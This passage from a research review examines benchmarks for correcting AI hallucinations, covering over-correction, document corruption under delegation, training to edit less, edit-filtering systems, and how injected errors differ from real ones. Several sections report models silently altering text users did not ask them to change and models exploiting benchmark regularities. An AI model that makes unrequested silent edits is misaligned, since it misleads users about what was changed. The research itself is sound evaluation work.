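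Ordinary similarity measures miss much of this damage. Laban and colleagues compared such measures with their own scores on documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%. The rank correlation was about 0.40 for measures of shared text and 0.47 for GPT-5.4 as a judge, where 1 is perfect agreement. A correction benchmark that uses only overall similarity to check what was preserved could therefore miss a changed quantity in an otherwise intact document.

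All four GPT models tested with tools to read files, write files and run code did worse than they did without tools, by about six points on average. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, one commenter objected that a model with only these file tools still has to rewrite whole files. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert text without rewriting the rest of the file.

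The objection is fair, and Laban and colleagues note that their tools were basic. Better editing commands might not help much with splitting and merging a ledger, which involves moving nearly everything in it, but they should help much more with replacing one wrong name in an article.

The method also can't show which of the two edits in a pair caused the damage. Models carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of sampled editing steps, which may have made the changes easier to undo and raised the scores. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written in response to the public discussion, describes the work as a controlled evaluation and part of an effort to understand the gap between benchmark performance and certain real-world tasks.

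There don't appear to be published scores for models released since then. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the 25% figure is probably out of date for the best current models.

DELEGATE-52 doesn't test hallucination correction either. Its documents contain no planted errors, and its instructions require large changes. A single correction pass over an article should do much less damage, since Laban and colleagues found that local edits were easier than restructuring a document. The results apply more directly to correctors that revise a text repeatedly, as *FactCorrector* does. They also suggest that long documents need more protection, because GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

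### Telling or training the model to change less

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to stick to the text. Li and colleagues told the models to write their summaries using only the information in the text and not their own knowledge. With noise-based names, this roughly halved the rate of silent repairs for GPT-4.1 (from nearly 6% to below 2.5%) and GPT-4o.

That instruction would be wrong for a correction task without a source, because a model can only know that "road" should be "railway" from its own knowledge. A corrector needs an instruction more like the one in the code experiment, which was to make the repair and leave everything else unchanged. Such an instruction reduces over-correction but doesn't eliminate it. Kai and colleagues told models to change as little as possible, yet most of GLM-4.7's edits to paragraphs with only a factual error were wrong.

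Training can make the habit more lasting, though the method matters. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on faulty programs in several ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the smallest repairs. In reinforcement learning, it generated 16 repairs for each program and received a reward for each one:

> reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests
>
> reward = −0.2, if it fails

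A working repair with an excess distance above 0.3 therefore earns less than a failed one.

| Training | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess distance, new faults | Change on a general coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The supervised model had learned to undo the kinds of fault in its training data. Its tiny excess distance on new faults means little, because the measure covers only successful repairs and the model failed on more than half of the programs. The model trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well on new faults as on familiar ones. It also made smaller edits to real bugs in Java, a language it hadn't trained on for this task, but it fixed only 7% of them.

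An editing model trained on injected factual errors runs the same risk of learning patterns specific to the way the errors were injected. Reinforcement learning would be harder to apply to prose, because no test can show that a correction is right. If the errors were planted, corrections could be compared with the original text instead, but a strict comparison would penalise other valid corrections.

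The quality of the training examples matters too. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, studied models that correct machine translations. GPT-5.2 classified 49.5% of a sample of the professional translators' edits to their English–Sinhala literary texts as purely stylistic. A model trained on such edits isn't shown which changes were necessary. After training, Gemma 3 1B made the translations slightly worse on average, raising the share of edits needed to reach the human version from 24.98% to 25.85%.

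Wijesiri and colleagues then penalised the trained model, as it wrote, for departing from the translation it had received. For each possible next word *y*:

> new weight of *y* = the model's probability of *y* × e^(−λ*d*)

Here *d* is 0 if the word occurs at about the same point in the input and 1 if it doesn't, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 2.5, a new word keeps about 8% of its weight. On the literary texts, the score kept improving as the penalty grew, until the model was in effect copying its input, which suggests that its edits did not help on average. On much poorer translations, a moderate penalty did better than both copying and editing without a penalty.

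The penalty applies equally to necessary and unnecessary new words. In the bridge passage, it would count against "railway" and "Edinburgh" as much as against "is the work of". Relaxing the penalty wherever the model was confident made the results worse. The uniform penalty gave 24.98%, while two versions based on the model's confidence gave 25.37% and 25.72%. Edits made with high confidence may be no more likely to correct an actual error.

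### Returning only the changed words

Editing commands like those in ErrataBench limit what a model can damage, but the model still has to find the error and write a suitable replacement.

Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, found that a model can fail badly at correcting errors even when it is told where they are. The texts were historical newspapers and books that software had converted from scanned pages, misreading some letters. A small model, Qwen3-8B, received the exact location of each error, taken from the answer key, and had to write only the replacement. About 2.75% of the characters were wrong before correction and 5.62% afterwards. When the model rewrote the whole text without knowing where the errors were, the rate fell to 2.47%.

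Most failures involved the form of the answer. Of 13,167 replacements, the system rejected 5,229 because they were too long or lacked the required tags, and another 4,677 repeated the error unchanged. Of the remaining 3,261, only 331 matched the reference, while 970 repeated the error and added some of the text that followed it. Inserting such an answer duplicates words already in the document.

The result applies to one small, untrained model and one prompt. The best models fixed nearly all of ErrataBench's errors through editing commands, so short output can work. But a model may need practice with the format, access to the surrounding text, and a chance to retry a malformed edit. Without these, restricting its output can do more harm than letting it rewrite freely.

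### Rewriting first and rejecting edits afterwards

Fonseca Cacho therefore developed EditVeto, which lets the model rewrite the whole text and then undoes the edits that seem unhelpful. It works in four steps.

1. A language model reads the full text and writes a corrected version.
2. A program aligns the two versions character by character and divides the differences into separate edits.
3. A second, much smaller model estimates the probability that each edit is helpful. It sees the proposed replacement and 60 characters of context on either side.
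4. The system keeps the edits that score above a threshold of about 0.5 and restores the old text everywhere else.

In the bridge passage, suppose a model corrects both planted errors but also rewords a correct phrase as "is the work of". A good filter would keep "railway" and "Edinburgh" and reject the rewording, leaving a perfect answer. But if the model had missed the error "road", the filter couldn't correct it, because it can only accept or reject changes the model proposed.

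To train the filter, Fonseca Cacho had two Qwen3 models rewrite texts with known answers, then applied each edit alone to see whether it brought the text closer to the answer. The filter learned from the edits that helped or harmed. On 590 new texts, it lowered the error rate of all five language models in the first round of tests. Two of those models had played no part in its training. The table gives the share of wrong characters, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Without correction, that share was 2.26%.

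| System | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 1.49% | 1.06% |
| BLOCR, a competition entry | 1.06% | 0.96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained for the task (later test, retrained filter) | 0.72% | 0.71% |
| BnF-Mistral, the competition winner | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The filter helped most when the language model made many harmful edits. It made the winning system worse, because when nearly all of a system's edits are right, most of the rejected ones are right too. It also raised the error rate of four of the five models on French newspapers. A fixed threshold is therefore risky, and a user would first have to check how often the corrector's edits are wrong.

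The rewriting model's confidence was again a poor guide to whether its edits helped. Fonseca Cacho tested a filter based only on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this filter scored 0.62 to 0.63 at telling helpful edits from harmful ones, compared with about 0.95 for the trained filter. A version of the trained filter that did not use the probabilities did almost as well.

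A filter for corrections to misread letters can often rely on spelling and context, but misread letters aren't hallucinations. The same kind of filter could probably learn to reject "is the work of" as a needless edit. To judge a change from 1890 to 1889, it would need the bridge's opening date, either from training or from a source. A filter for factual corrections would therefore have to check each edit against evidence, which produces false alarms. It would have fewer claims to check, though, because it could ignore everything the corrector left unchanged.

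### When a larger rewrite is justified

Some corrections require changing more than the wrong word. If the bridge passage continues with "Its four lanes are often full", that sentence has to change when "road" is corrected to "railway". Kruthof's EditPropBench requires such updates, and a benchmark that counted them as over-correction would reward inconsistent text. EditVeto could also produce inconsistent text, because it judges each edit separately and might keep "railway" but restore the sentence about lanes.

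A large edit can also be a valid way to fix a fault. Zhu and colleagues had a person inspect 100 working repairs with high excess distances. Of those with a clear verdict, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes, but the rest were legitimate. Evaluators should therefore inspect a repair with a high excess distance before counting it as over-correction.

The quality of the original text also matters. The low-quality translations in the study by Wijesiri and colleagues had so many errors that even a small model's edits improved them. When most sentences are faulty, there is little worth preserving, and a new version written from reliable sources may be easier to check than dozens of separate repairs.

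A user can also ask for a rewrite, which is why Zhu and colleagues leave new features and deliberate restructuring out of their test. Without such a request, the standard in AlShikh's test is sensible. The model should do what the user asked or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the main text. For the pupil's essay, that would mean a summary that keeps "west of Aberdeen", followed by a note that the bridge is west of Edinburgh. Li and colleagues' scoring wouldn't count this answer as a silent repair, because it contains both names.

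## Whether injected errors resemble real hallucinations

A model that restores "railway" and "Edinburgh" in the bridge passage has corrected two errors that someone deliberately inserted. The errors in an article that another model wrote may be longer, closer together and harder to separate from the true statements around them. A score on injected errors predicts how well a model will correct such an article only if the injected errors resemble the ones in the article.

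Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural benchmarks collect errors that models make during an ordinary task. Semi-natural benchmarks also use models' own errors but provoke them, for example by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question. Synthetic benchmarks, such as HADES, create errors directly. Belikova and Rykov treat every score as depending on both the detector and the benchmark, so a detector that scores well on synthetic errors may not score well on natural ones.

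### The same models on injected and real errors

*DetailVerifyBench* tests models on real and injected errors using the same images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions for 1,000 images, and annotators corrected its mistakes. The researchers then injected new errors into the corrected captions. The tested models had to mark the wrong words in both the original captions and the ones with injected errors. The table gives F1 scores for five of these models.

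| Model | Injected errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Every model in the study did worse on real errors than on injected ones, and the gap was small only for models that did badly on both. A different mix of error types doesn't explain the gap, because it also appears within individual types. When a caption misquoted text visible in the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 87% of the wrong words if the error was injected and 37% if it was real. For wrong colours, the figures were 73% and 11%.

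The ranking of the models changed much less. The rank correlation between the two sets of F1 scores was 0.856, and the researchers conclude that injected errors are good enough for comparing models. Injected errors are better for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing among the strongest. For the seven models that did best on real errors, the correlation calculated from the published, rounded scores is only about 0.37.

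These results are for captions, where the evidence is a picture. The closest comparison for text is Cao and colleagues' news corrector, which also fixed far fewer real errors than artificial ones.

### Errors that newspapers printed

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* uses 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. The researchers sorted them into 11 types and built a synthetic test that imitates seven of these types.

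| Type | Printed | Correct | Number of corrections | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State | Oregon State | 57 | Yes |
| Phrase | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte" | "criticised KPMG" | 30 | No |
| Number | 30 million yen | 35 million yen | 29 | Yes |
| Date | June 2020 | June 2021 | 24 | Yes |
| Wrong characters with the same sound | Honda (本田) | Honda (本多) | 23 | Yes |
| Related term | Sales | Operating profit | 18 | No |
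| Order of magnitude | 2 tons | 20,000 tons | 15 | Yes |
| Opposite | Employment rate | Unemployment rate | 14 | Yes |
| Unit or period | Per barrel | Per gallon | 11 | Yes |
| Other word | "proposed" | "expected to propose" | 9 | No |
| Grammar | "11th 1st" | "November 1st" | 4 | No |

Of the 234 corrections, 200 fixed a wrong word or number, which suggests that short replacements imitate newspaper errors fairly well. Another 30 required a new phrase rather than a single changed word.

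For the synthetic test, the researchers took Nikkei articles from December 2020 and replaced every mention of a chosen word or number. This produced 1,100 altered texts, and they added 100 unchanged ones. The models had to find the errors without a search engine but did not have to correct them. GPT-5.4, which received six worked examples, did best, with F1 scores of 43.8% for identifying the wrong sentence and 52.0% for identifying the wrong words. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were errors, but it found only 38.8% of the wrong words.

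The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on 147 of the real errors, leaving out those in tables and figures and those that needed more than a word replacement. Its F1 fell to 10.6% for sentences and 16.9% for words.

All four F1 scores come from GPT-5.4 with six examples, so a change of model can't explain the drop, but the test texts differ. The real errors come from four years of articles and the synthetic errors from one month. Wrong names make up 45% of the synthetic errors but 24% of the published corrections. The synthetic test leaves out swaps between related terms, such as "sales" for "operating profit", because they often left the statement true. It also contains 75 errors that a reader could spot from the grammar or the replacement alone, and 30 altered texts that contain no error.

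The mix of error types probably accounts for little of the drop. The researchers repeated the synthetic test with articles from Wikinews, where GPT-5.4's lowest word-level score for any error type was 34.0%, for dates, which is still twice its score on the real errors. A more likely explanation is that every real error had already got past the newspaper's editors, while a program put the synthetic ones straight into the test. The researchers themselves suggest that real errors more often depend on unstated background knowledge.

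People made these errors, so the drop shows how poorly a synthetic score transfers to real articles, but not how well it transfers to model hallucinations. The researchers also examined 620 false answers from two hallucination datasets. Only one contained wrong characters that sound the same as the right ones, a wrong order of magnitude or a wrong unit, although these three types made up 21% of the newspaper corrections. The false answers often swapped one name for another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another. In this respect, replacing "Edinburgh" with "Aberdeen" resembles a model's error more than a typing slip does.

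Detectors trained on injected errors can also transfer well to human errors. *HalluPeer* trained a detector only on injected errors, and it found every hallucination that experts had marked in authentic peer reviews. As with Llama-3.3-70B on *ReFACT*, judging this result also requires considering the false alarms.

### Errors in text that models wrote

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled errors in unaltered text. Their dataset, *HalluEntity*, contains 157 biographies by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 units averaging 1.63 words. GPT-4o labelled each unit as true or false using the FActScore project's judgements of atomic claims, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. They call the units entities, but these include ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking" and words such as "he" and "on", which count as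 correct.

About 15% of the units were false, or roughly 18 of the 120 in an average biography. A typical correction benchmark contains far fewer injected errors, and a corrector can use the true statements around them as clues. The surrounding text is much less useful if a model has invented someone's birthplace, school and employer.

The errors also clustered towards the ends of sentences. Of the first six words in a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that a man "was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", which gets the date right but the place wrong. English sentences tend to open with a subject that is already known and add details later, so an injector that picks words at random would put too many errors near the start.

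Numbers had the highest hallucination rate (36.2%), followed by common nouns (33.6%), proper nouns (30.9%) and adjectives (28.9%). Injecting errors into names and numbers is therefore reasonable, but a benchmark that changed nothing else would miss many false descriptions. These rates are only a rough guide, because every word in a false phrase counts as hallucinated even if changing one would repair it.

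Yeh and colleagues suspect that errors injected into human-written text may be "overly synthetic", but they did not run the same detector on both injected and real errors. Their data also come from one early version of ChatGPT and one kind of text, so newer models may make fewer errors or have a different distribution of errors.

Labels show where the errors are, but not how much text a person would change to repair them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had 40 people correct 150 Chinese answers written by language models. Each person rewrote 15 answers using either Google or GPT-4o, and four people rewrote each answer, which gave 600 rewrites. The instructions were to make the answer factually correct, keep its structure and style, and avoid unnecessary major changes.

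The edits were still large. On average, each person deleted about 237 tokens per answer and inserted about 109, whereas the two amounts would be nearly equal in a benchmark made by swapping words. People also disagreed about how much to delete. An answer had, on average, 269 tokens that at least half of its four editors deleted, but only 157 that all four deleted.

The study counts tokens, not separate edits, so it doesn't measure how scattered the changes were, but its examples suggest that they often fell in several places. One answer said that the director David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, from 1993, and that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The annotator changed the year to 2016 and the title to *Lights Out*, then deleted the sentence about the prize. If a benchmark builder had started from the correct answer and swapped the title, the sentence about the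 prize would not have appeared. The researchers have published the edits, so the separate changes would be easy to count.

The 150 answers probably need more editing than typical answers, because they come from a dataset whose builders chose answers that appeared to contain hallucinations. Some had also broken down into nonsense. For example, one list of films includes the phrase "18% White".

### Errors in the model's own answer

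Correction benchmarks usually place the corrupted text in the user's message, but a model may also have to catch an error in an answer it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared the two by placing the same error in either position. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when the model's own answer began with the 3, it stopped there without correcting it.

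Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

> blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own answer. Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy.

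| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School maths with injected reasoning errors | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder maths with errors from model-written solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain why the models failed to correct errors that appeared to be their own, because they could correct the same errors when a user appeared to have made them.

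Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In typical fine-tuning datasets, more than half of the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. In two datasets of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in the first and 170 in the second. When Tsui trained one model on 5,306 examples from the first dataset, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%. Models already trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure applies mainly to an older kind of model.

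Tsui also tested models on their own errors, a comparison more relevant to correction benchmarks. When the error was placed in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65% of injected errors in school maths but only about 10% of its own mathematical errors. Leaving out two sets of especially hard problems raised the latter figure only to 12%. The model recovered from 11% of its own factual errors.

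This difference arises at least partly because an injected error can fall on a fact that the model knows well, while a model's own errors are concentrated where its knowledge or reasoning is weak. A score on injected errors therefore probably overstates how well a model can correct its own writing. It may better indicate how well the model corrects text by another model, whose weaknesses are different.

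Copying the form of a model's errors doesn't remove this problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an injector for multiplication problems that covered nearly all of a model's own errors and often reproduced them exactly. Training on these injected errors still failed to make models correct themselves. Tsui's training examples may have worked better because they came from reasoning models and showed those models reconsidering their own steps.

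### Memorised or mistaken originals

If a model was trained on the original article, it may restore a word because it has memorised the sentence. Benchmarks based on Wikipedia are particularly prone to this problem. Qiu and colleagues generate fresh corrupted samples so that models can't memorise the test items, but a model may still have memorised the old Wikipedia passages in which the new errors are placed.

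Using articles published after the model's training ended prevents this, but the model then can't know facts that were new in those articles, such as the recent cybersecurity fine in *CLFEC*. A benchmark builder can avoid that problem by supplying a source or by planting errors only in older facts. Comparing scores on old and new articles would also roughly show how much memory helps.

The original text may also contain errors. A model that corrects one of them then loses marks for over-correction, and this risk is greater when a model wrote the answer key, as with VELI5. *HalluPeer* uses human reviews as its originals, and human reviewers also make unsupported claims. It therefore used a language model to compare each review with the summary written for the final decision on the reviewed paper, and kept only the reviews that clearly agreed with the summary. *HalluPeer* acknowledges that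 such a summary is not a factual ground truth.

Expert checks are more reliable but expensive. *DetailVerifyBench* had annotators cross-check each other's corrections and sent back any batch with an acceptance rate below 97%. For long articles, it would be cheaper to run several models first and have an expert examine only the places where they made the same unexpected change, since the original is most likely to be wrong there.

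### Predictable numbers of errors and recognisable wording

If every text contains exactly one error, a model can learn to look for one and then stop. Worked examples with one error each could have a similar effect. Error-free control texts reveal this behavior, but only if there are enough of them. In the newspaper study's synthetic test, only 100 of the 1,200 texts were unchanged, so a model that flagged something in every text would raise a false alarm on only one text in twelve.

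A model can also learn to report no errors. About 32% of the newspaper study's training texts were unchanged. After full retraining on this set, the small model Gemma-4-8B answered that most test texts contained no factual errors. Of the words it marked, 98.3% were errors, but it found only 7.0% of the errors.

Tan and colleagues scale the number of injected errors to the length of the passage. This avoids overloading short passages, but a model could still learn the usual density. A random number of errors, from none to several, would be harder to exploit.

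The wording of injected errors can also make them detectable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how closely answers matched the wording of reference answers. On HaluEval, a dataset of answers generated by ChatGPT, this measure separated false answers from true ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two datasets of answers that models had written freely, it did no better than guessing. HaluEval's true and false answers therefore differ in wording far more than they would if only the facts had changed. A corrector may still be unable to spot the false answers by style alone, because the measure uses the right answer, which a corrector doesn't have.

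Some of the clues that reveal injected errors also occur in real hallucinations. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), false answers tend to be longer than true ones both in HaluEval and in answers that a Mistral model generated. Matching the lengths of true and false answers would therefore remove a shortcut from a benchmark, but also a clue that exists in real text. Word probability is a less dependable clue, since it helped to reveal the replacements in HADES but separated false units from true ones in *HalluEntity* with a score of only 0.57.

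Using several injectors makes it harder for a model to rely on one injector's style. Tan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and varied the worked examples in the prompts. *HalluPeer* uses a stricter test, with errors from injectors whose output the model hasn't trained on. Errors written by people would help too, because models from different companies may write errors in similar ways.

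### The case for injecting errors

Despite these problems, natural errors are a poor replacement for injected ones. They are rare and slow to label, and Qiu and colleagues point out that they are also unpredictable and differ between models. The newspaper researchers got 147 usable test cases from four years of Nikkei corrections, but 1,100 synthetic ones from one month of articles.

An exact answer key also avoids disputes over how to repair an error. In the rewriting study, a person needed about four minutes per answer, and people working on the same answer often deleted different words. Anyone building a benchmark from those rewrites would have to decide which to accept.

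The savings from injecting errors depend on having a correct original. Annotation for *DetailVerifyBench* cost 17 yuan for each caption that contained an error and 12 yuan for each that didn't, or about 15,100 yuan for the set. Injecting errors afterwards required no further annotation, but people had already corrected the captions. Edited articles usually don't need to be corrected first.

Injection also lets benchmark builders cover rare errors and adjust the difficulty. The real captions contained only one error about the camera angle or shot, while the injected set has 92. *DetailVerifyBench* filters out injected errors that can be detected without the picture. Two rounds of filtering lowered GPT-5.2's F1 from 0.63 to 0.43, but a third made no difference, so filtering can make the errors harder only up to a point.

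Some questions require injected errors. Tsui could compare the same mistake in two positions because the experiment controlled where it appeared. Injected errors work better alongside natural ones for predicting performance on real text. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in mathematical models written by language models, includes clean, injected and natural cases. Its natural set has 484 expert-labelled outputs from each tested model, so researchers can use it to check whether a detector that finds injected errors also finds the ones models make themselves.
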